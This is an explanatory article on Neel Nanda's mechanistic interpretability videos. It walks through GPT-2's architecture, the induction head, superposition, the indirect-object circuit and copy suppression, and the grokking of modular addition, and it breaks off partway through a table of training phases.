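# Neel Nanda's YouTube channel on mechanistic interpretability

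## What the channel is, and its tutorials on building a transformer

Neel Nanda's YouTube channel consists of long, lightly edited videos about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts and numbers to learn how it computes its outputs. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has posted the videos since October 2022. Most are about transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models. A transformer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

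Nanda writes in *About Me* that he earned a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020, did internships at two trading firms and decided against finance. He then spent a year on AI safety internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told the podcast The Inside View, in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that nothing in that year really clicked. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field. He and colleagues there wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which he covered in his first walkthrough. He left Anthropic to do independent research, and was about to join DeepMind when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Wiblin reports that Nanda expected to be an individual contributor at DeepMind.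 The team's lead stepped down within a few months and Nanda took over. He told Wiblin that he had not known whether he would be any good at it.

Nanda usually compares the field to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary file that is hard to read, and a reverse engineer works back from the binary to the source. A neural network never had source code, because training adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the method those numbers carry out. Nanda told Filan that the core of the field is taking a single trained network and understanding it, even if that takes a long time. He hopes that researchers could then tell a system that behaves well from one that has learned to deceive. Filan asked whether such knowledge might speed up AI development more than it helps safety. Nanda said this was by far his best guess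 for how his work could do net harm, and he had no confident answer.

Nanda has since grown more pessimistic about the ambitious version of the field, a change that began in mid 2024 according to *Neel Nanda*, his MATS profile. MATS is a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, in which he supervises a group. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes his team's move from full reverse engineering towards safety problems where they can measure progress with today's models. He made the 2022 and 2023 videos earlier, when his aims were more ambitious.

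The idea for the channel came from Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had filmed himself reading an interactive paper and playing with its graphics, like a gamer's "let's play" video. People liked it, and it took trivial effort compared with writing a paper. Nanda thought *A Mathematical Framework* was a very good paper that most people did not understand. He told The Inside View that one evening, in a call booth at a Bay Area co-working space, he recorded himself talking through it for three hours, until 3 a.m., using a laptop microphone and drawing the diagrams on the trackpad. He had already made ten hours of video revision lectures on Cambridge mathematics.

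Nanda's website lists that recording under 14 October 2022. It is a paper walkthrough, a video in which he reads through a research paper and comments on it, alone or with guests. He soon usually had guests, partly because he procrastinates over recording alone but turns up for appointments. On 7 November 2022 he posted a session with three of the researchers who wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*. His first recording of himself doing research in real time, mistakes included, is dated 1 November 2022 and is about whether a transformer can work out the positions of its tokens unaided. A call in which he advises on someone else's project followed on 4 February 2023, and a coded replication of a paper on 12 March 2023. The list ends in July 2023, so it doesn't show whether he has posted anything in 2026. The channel added talks to trainees in 2025.

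### The two tutorials

All of these videos require some knowledge of the transformer, which Nanda teaches in two tutorials, "What is a Transformer?" (about an hour) and "Implementing GPT-2 From Scratch" (about an hour and a half). GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its smallest version, GPT-2 small, is a standard model to study in the field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, a page for people with one weekend to spend on a project, Nanda labels the first video "important" and the second "recommended". For unfamiliar terms he refers readers to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he wrote because the field's jargon was scattered across many papers. The tone is encouraging throughout, and in a guide to the prerequisites Nanda and Smith say that newcomers wildly overestimate the skills they need.

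The upload date is uncertain. One podcast index gives 1 May 2023, but the quickstart guide, dated 31 January 2023 on Nanda's site, recommends both videos and gives their lengths. The description of the 12 March replication video also links to the tutorial. Nanda may have edited either page later, but the May date could be right only if he had edited both, so January 2023 or earlier looks more likely.

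### One sentence through GPT-2 small

*Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner's build that uses Nanda's code as its reference, tests the model with the prompt "I live in France, and I speak", which it should continue with "French".

The first step is to split the text into tokens. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary by starting with 256 single symbols and repeatedly adding the most common sequence not yet included. A space followed by "t" is an early addition, according to *transformers explained again*, a post by a viewer who wrote all the code along with Nanda's video. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The test sentence becomes eight tokens, including one for the comma. A space is part of the token that follows it, so the "I" that opens the sentence and the " I" before "speak" are different tokens. The software adds a start-of-text token at the front, so the model receives nine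 whole numbers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary.

The embedding turns each index into a vector. It is a table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and the model looks up the row for each token. The table holds 38.6 million numbers, close to a third of the 124 million in the whole model. A second table, the positional embedding, has 1,024 rows, one for each position in the longest text that GPT-2 accepts. The model adds the first row to the first token's vector, the second row to the second token's, and so on. Without this step the model would lose the order of the words, because attention (explained below) compares tokens pair by pair. Nanda explained to The Inside View that nothing in the comparison marks tokens 15 and 16 as neighbours.

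The sum of the two embeddings is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. For the test sentence it is a grid of 9 by 768 numbers, and it keeps that shape to the end. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each made up of an attention step and an MLP layer, and both only ever add to the stream. If E is the token embedding, P the positional embedding, and Aₙ and Mₙ what the attention step and the MLP layer of layer n contribute, then the final stream is

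E + P + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A₁₂ + M₁₂).

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also presents the architecture as a series of vector additions. This matters for interpretability because a researcher can remove one term from the sum and examine what that part contributed.

The model normalises a copy of the stream before each attention step and each MLP layer. Layer normalisation takes the 768 numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2.24, so it becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Normalising keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much over many layers.

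### Attention in small numbers

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in every layer, 144 in all. Each head has its own four matrices. Three of them convert the normalised vector at a position into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. How well the query at one position matches the key at another determines how much of the second position's value the head moves to the first. The fourth matrix converts the result back into 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream.

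This example uses invented figures for three tokens, "France", "I" and "speak", and a head whose queries and keys each have four numbers instead of 64. The keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for "France", (1, 0, 0, 1) for "I" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "speak", and the query at "speak" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

The head scores how well a query matches a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The score is 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6 for "France", 2 for "I" and 0 for "speak" itself. The head then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a vector, so that vectors with more entries do not automatically give bigger scores. The divisor is 8 in GPT-2 small and 2 here, which gives scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0.

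Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Here e³ = 20.09, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which total 23.80, so the weights are 0.844 for "France", 0.114 for "I" and 0.042 for "speak". "France" scored two points higher than "I" and gets about seven times the weight. If the values, shortened to two numbers each, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is (0.886, 0.156), which comes mostly from the value for "France". In a real head with this pattern, information about the country would be available at "speak", where the model has to predict the name of a language.

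The mask matters at the previous token, "I". The model must predict "speak" there, so no information from "speak" may reach that position. Suppose the query at "I" is (0, 2, 0, 2). The divided scores are then 1 for "France", 1 for "I" and 2 for "speak", and softmax would put 0.58 of the weight on "speak". To prevent this, the head replaces every score for a later position with a very large negative number before the softmax. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Each head computes 81 scores for the nine tokens of the test sentence and masks 36 of them.

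The mask lets the prediction at each position use everything up to that position and nothing after it. A single run over a text therefore gives a fair prediction at every position, and training uses all of them. Learners do misunderstand the mask. Stevens (2023) had its role wrong at first and reports in *Questions I had about transformers*, notes from watching Nanda's videos, that ChatGPT confirmed the mistake.

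### From the MLP layer to the logits

After attention has moved information between positions, the MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. Each MLP layer has about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the twelve attention heads just before it combined. It is harder to work out what those weights compute than what a head attends to, and several of the papers Nanda reads on the channel are about this problem.

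After all twelve layers have added their output to the stream, the model normalises it one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has 768 rows and 50,257 columns. This produces the logits, which are scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Each of the nine positions has a full set of logits, and in *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* "French" has the highest score at the last position. To generate longer text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

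The usual measure of error in training is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, and a freshly initialised GPT-2 starts near there. The values in the tables and matrices above all start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in whatever direction lowers the loss. No one assigns a job to a particular head, so interpretability researchers have to find out what job, if any, it acquired in training.

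### The notebook and its tests

"Implementing GPT-2 From Scratch" comes with a template notebook, a document of runnable code with gaps that the learner fills in one component at a time: layer normalisation, the two embeddings, attention, the MLP layer, the block that joins them, and the unembedding. Nanda estimates that this takes two to eight hours, and says that anyone who finishes has "a solidly deep understanding of transformers". He tells beginners to work in Colab, Google's free online service, and strongly warns them against getting drawn into setting up software.

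*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* uses two kinds of test to check the learner's components. The first feeds random numbers to a component and prints the shape of the output. The second loads the real GPT-2's weights into the component, runs the same input through the learner's version and the original, and prints the percentage of values that agree to within a small tolerance. The second test catches many more mistakes. For example, if the learner normalises across the tokens of the sentence instead of across the 768 numbers at each position, the output will still have the right shape, but the values will not match. If the learner forgets the mask, only the last of the nine positions will be right, because it is the only one with no later tokens to hide.

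Each component has its own test, so learners can catch an error in the component where they made it, rather than three hours later when the finished model produces gibberish. *GPT-2 From Scratch*, which another learner built while following the tutorial, checks its parts against the original in the same way. It uses TransformerLens, the open-source library Nanda started for reading and changing a model's internal values.

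A perfect score shows that the code is right, but the learner may still get details of the model wrong. In the post *transformers explained again*, a viewer who followed the video to the end credits it with filling most of their remaining gaps in understanding. But the post gives GPT-2 vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, while the figures for GPT-2 small are 768 and 1,024. The viewer's own code used the correct 768, which the post mentions as the size of "a smaller version".

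Training gets less attention. The notebook covers a model that OpenAI had already trained, and the video cuts the training demonstration short. *GPT-2 From Scratch* does add a small training loop and runs it on text.

*Let's build GPT* (Karpathy, 2023) is a better-known alternative for viewers who want to watch a model learn. The video, posted on 17 January 2023, runs almost two hours and also builds a transformer in code from an empty file. It is the seventh in Karpathy's course *zero to hero*, which starts from the basics of how networks train. The task is deliberately small, with a model that predicts single characters from a set of 65 and trains only on a one-megabyte file of Shakespeare. Karpathy sets aside a tenth of the file to check for memorising, trains the simplest possible predictor as a baseline, and then introduces attention about an hour into the video as an improvement on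 plain averaging over earlier characters. By the end, the model can generate endless imitation Shakespeare.

Karpathy says in *Let's build GPT* that he wants viewers to understand how ChatGPT works "under the hood". Nanda also teaches for understanding, but of a different thing. Karpathy explains how to make a language model, and judges success by whether the loss falls and the text improves. In Nanda's exercise, learners copy an existing model until they know the name, shape and purpose of every intermediate number, then check that the copy's numbers match the original's. Their code differs for the same reason. nanoGPT, the compact program Karpathy tours near the end, handles all the heads of a layer in one batch, which is faster. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* keeps a separate set of matrices for each head, which makes it easy to see what a single head does, or to switch it off and see what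 the model gets wrong.

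## Videos that read through research papers

The first paper Nanda read on the channel, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treats each attention head as a separate unit, as his GPT-2 notebook does. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls it the coolest paper he has had the privilege of working on, but very long, dense and at times confusing. He reads through it for nearly three hours, commenting on which parts people undervalue, which are a waste of time and which he thinks replicate. He adds that these opinions are his own and that he does not expect his co-authors to agree with any particular remark.

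Anthropic's researchers had recorded videos on the same material in 2021, and the paper links to them in several sections. In Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, they compare the recordings to talks at a research group meeting, warn that errors are very possible, and note that the finished paper supersedes the first few videos. Nanda made his separate walkthrough almost ten months after the paper came out.

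### Two circuits in every head

An attention head has query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O. If x is the vector at the current position and y is the vector at an earlier one, the head's score for the pair, before scaling, is the dot product of Qx and Ky, which equals xᵀ(QᵀK)y. If the head gives all its weight to the earlier position, it adds (OV)y to the residual stream at the current one. The four matrices therefore act only in two pairs. The QK circuit, QᵀK, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, OV, determines what it moves from them.

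Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment. A researcher runs the model once, recording every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLP layers, and ignoring layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the researcher can read each token's effect from the matrices.

The paper builds up from the smallest possible model, a transformer with no attention layers. This model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. The best it can do is learn which pairs of tokens are common, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

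With one attention layer, the model can also use an earlier token. Combining a head's two circuits with the embedding and unembedding gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table holds the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the other holds how much attending to a given token changes each logit. Together they describe skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, after "keep … in", the head raises the logit for "mind". By the paper's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mostly copying, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to predict that token next.

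The split into two tables also predicts a kind of mistake. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep". The OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The authors often found such errors in real heads. They were more cautious about claiming to fully understand the one-layer model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding to knowing how to query a huge database.

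### How two heads continue a repeated phrase

A second layer allows one head to use another's output. The most important result is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, it predicts B when A appears again. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "sat", it attends to "cat" and adds a vector to the stream recording that the previous token was "cat". In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the updated stream, so the key at "sat" now contains information about "cat". The query at the second "cat" matches that key, so the head attends to "sat". Its OV circuit then copies the token, which raises the logit for "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the same two heads can predict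 "on", then each later token in the phrase.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "sat" would contain only "sat" and its position. It could still copy "sat" if it had learned in training that "sat" often follows "cat", but an induction head doesn't rely on such statistics. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token and has almost no effect.

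These models had no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The paper suggests that this approach could explain less than a third of a normal model, since many heads also interact with the MLP layers.

The next paper in the series, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. Nanda was also an author of this paper. It suggests that the heads in large models match approximately, so that a phrase similar to A is enough for them to predict something similar to B.

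For "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window early in training, as most of the in-context learning appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to that time too. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers rated it as medium strength because something else in the same window could be responsible.

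*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the causal part of the claim in a small model whose training can be described by 19 numbers. Three of them grew large and together form an induction head. The loss fell as the head emerged, and the head emerged slightly faster when the researchers let only those three numbers change. The experiment does not test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

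In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda reads through the paper with Charles Frye of the teaching group Full-Stack Deep Learning. He hoped that people who had not read the paper could follow the video, though he expected those who knew *A Mathematical Framework* to get more out of it. The two got only partway through the paper, and Nanda planned a more technical second part.

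### Superposition, and the dispute about neurons

A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in an MLP layer. Interpretability would be easier if each neuron stood for one thing, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) shows that this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

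The pentagon works because the features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. The network's last step turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31s as well. Errors arise when several features are active at once. If each is independently absent 90% of the time, an active feature is the only one active about two-thirds of the time. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

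In *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda discusses the paper with Jess Smith. He says they mostly keep to the paper's high-level ideas. The recording had audio and connection problems, and Smith edited it. The larger problem for viewers is that researchers now dispute how far superposition explains real neurons.

Cammarata, whose filmed reading gave Nanda the idea for the channel, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He thinks much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture is a neuron growing outwards from one meaning. For example, a neuron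 that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job.

In November, two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These concepts seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons give as sparse a description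 of a model as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate features.

Researchers disagree about how much follows. Even Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) say in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that some neurons really are polysemantic. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. Readable neurons are still less helpful if an explanation needs hundreds of thousands of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 models. As models grew, the share of neurons needed fell but the number rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

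The toy model still clearly demonstrates how superposition can arise, but these points weaken the inference from it to the neurons of a large model. The residual stream, which has no individual neurons, could still hold more features than dimensions.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The November 2022 walkthrough covers *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies a task that a real language model performs. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. A set of model parts that together carry out one identifiable task is called a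 circuit.

Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien join Nanda in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. He writes that he made the video partly to understand the paper better. The first part, about an hour long, is an overview of what they find most interesting. In the second, they read through the technical details together.

The circuit first detects the repetition. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads also detect the repetition, but less directly. A previous-token head has recorded at "went" that the token before it was "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". In a repeated phrase, this would help predict "went" again. Here, the output signals to later heads that "John" has already occurred, and where.

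Next the circuit suppresses the repeated name. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final token, "to", and put on average about half their attention on the second "John". They move two signals there, one for the name and one for the position where it first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect. Both signals change the queries of the heads that come next, so those heads attend less to "John".

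Three name mover heads then attend from the word "to" back to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the prediction. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors for various names through each head's OV circuit. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

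"Interpretability in the Wild" found these parts by working backwards from the logits. It measured the model's success as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". It then used path patching, which replaces the signal from one head to one chosen destination with the signal that head gives on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap shrank sharply, that connection mattered. Path patching first revealed the name movers, then the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on back towards the start of the model.

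### How well the circuit holds up

The paper tests the whole circuit by switching off every attention head outside it. It replaces each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three different names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain position but removes whose name it is. The remaining circuit produced a gap of 3.10, compared with the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

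That looks close, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads (described below) came within 0.1. A circuit can match the model's output while omitting the model's spare parts, so Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The two did agree when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the worst sets of heads to remove, the difference rose to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect, so the circuit leaves out something that the model uses. A third test found that every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original gap.

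The authors also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model depends on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the sentence about John's gift, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, it preferred "John" 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although the authors concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

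The MLP layers are the paper's largest gap. It studies only the attention heads and leaves the MLP layers running throughout. Most MLP layers could be switched off individually with little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were switched off together.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that switching off all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary" in their place, and the researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. This is a serious difficulty for the method, because someone who switches off a head and sees no change may conclude that the head does nothing, when another has replaced it. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables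 parts of a network and so may favor networks with backups.

Two further heads pushed against the right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls them negative name movers and speculates that they keep the model from being too confident in its answer. A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. Nanda supervised that project, and the channel has a walkthrough of the paper.

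They found that head 10.7 does the same job across ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On John and Mary sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it for the same reason and has no special role in finding indirect objects.

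The researchers measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does and comparing the model's predictions with those of the intact model. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the effect. The researchers could not say exactly when or how strongly it operates, or why models learn it.

The finding also explains part of the backup puzzle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers add 4 to the gap between "Mary" and "John" and the negative heads subtract 2. Switching off the name movers leaves the negative heads with little to suppress, so the gap falls by about 2 instead of 4. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are off. The signal that controls them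 remained largely unexplained. The researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this form of repair.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that "discovers" it may just be repeating what it learned in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads when simply asked about the circuit, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

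### What the authors' presence adds

A paper presents its results in their final order, and a reader new to the field may not know which ones surprised the researchers. In the overview, Wang, Conmy and Variengien discuss which results surprised them. Nanda's post also includes questions his guests had not settled. Variengien wanted to know what the negative name movers do on other text, and whether they ever help the prediction. *Copy Suppression*, with Conmy as one of its lead authors, answered both questions. Conmy suggested studying GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that seems to do the task by combining MLP layers. The post links to the paper's code and to two notebooks.

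The walkthroughs are less useful for checking whether the papers are right. Nanda helped write the first two papers on induction heads and supervised the one on copy suppression, and guests who explain their own work are probably less critical of it than others would be. No one reruns the experiments in the videos, and some videos cover only part of the paper. The videos can also become outdated. Elhage and colleagues added a correction to their paper's web page after finding that a software bug had distorted one of its diagrams. The 2022 video on indirect objects describes the negative heads as they were understood before *Copy Suppression*, so viewers need that paper as well.

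## Videos that reproduce results and record research as it happens

In the three-part coding tutorial *A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (2023), Nanda and Jess Smith reran experiments from a paper they wrote with three colleagues. The paper is about grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts solving unseen ones, long after its training accuracy is perfect. The channel also has a separate three-part reading of the same paper.

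In *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, Nanda calls the tutorial an experiment with a new format. He and Smith train a model until it groks in part 1, work out the method it has learned in part 2, and explain the sudden change in part 3.

### Training a small model to add

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps around to 17. The model takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and predicts the answer. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the model on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

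Their model has one layer, with four attention heads, a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

The model soon got every training pair right and almost none of the others. At around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* repeats the set-up and provides 400 copies of the model saved during training. In that run, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near chance for thousands of epochs. In a smaller version, which used addition modulo 53 and half the pairs for training, accuracy reached 99% on training pairs at epoch 93 and 90% on unseen pairs at epoch 1,637.

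Grokking depends on the training settings, and part 1 has a chapter on choosing what fraction of the data to train on. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, training and test loss fall together, with no delay. Weight decay also matters. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, trained over a thousand small models on another task and found that with too little weight decay, models only memorise. A moderate amount produces grokking, more makes them generalise immediately, and too much stops them learning anything.

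Nanda and Smith also spend almost six minutes on the slingshot mechanism, a rival explanation in which an instability in the training procedure can cause grokking without weight decay. Their own networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions).

### Addition as rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, so each step is a turn of about 3.19 degrees. Then 60 is a turn of 191.2 degrees and 70 is a turn of 223.0. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is one full circle plus 54.2 degrees. That is the position of 17, so adding the turns wraps the sum around at 113 without a separate step.

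The trained network does this with sines and cosines. Its embedding turns a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how fast the circle turns. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two inputs according to these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 60 and 70 with k = 1, the first line gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59 and the second gives 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81, the cosine and sine of 54.2 degrees. (Anyone checking the code against the paper should know that the paper misprints the cosine identity at first, and gives it correctly later.)

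The network then needs a logit for every possible answer c. It uses one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them in the weights between the MLP layer and the logits. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

A single circle separates the answers badly. With k = 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998. The network in the paper used five values of k, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, 18 scores only 0.71, but 25, also wrong, scores 0.998. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others, so if all five count equally, the totals are 5 for the correct answer, 17, compared with 1.4 for 25 and −2.0 for 18.

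### The evidence for the method

The main tool in part 2 is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. Applied to the embedding, it shows that only six of 56 frequencies are large, and later parts of the network make significant use of five. Nanda says viewers can read intermediate steps of the calculation from the activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs), and some steps directly from the weights.

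The paper's strongest evidence comes from deleting components and measuring the loss. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one key frequency from the logits, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. It was below one in a million before and after, so accuracy was perfect either way, but the drop means that whatever the network computes outside those frequencies slightly hurts it. They also found ten directions in the MLP layer's output, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

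The account of individual neurons is less complete, since a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512. Still, few networks have been explained this thoroughly, and none of the paper walkthroughs covers a circuit in a real language model that is explained nearly as well.

### Why the change looks sudden

Part 3 uses two progress measures to track how far the network has moved from memorisation to the rotation method during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in the logits. It falls as the rotation method becomes usable. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones has little effect on them. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend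 on rotation even for the pairs it had memorised.

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

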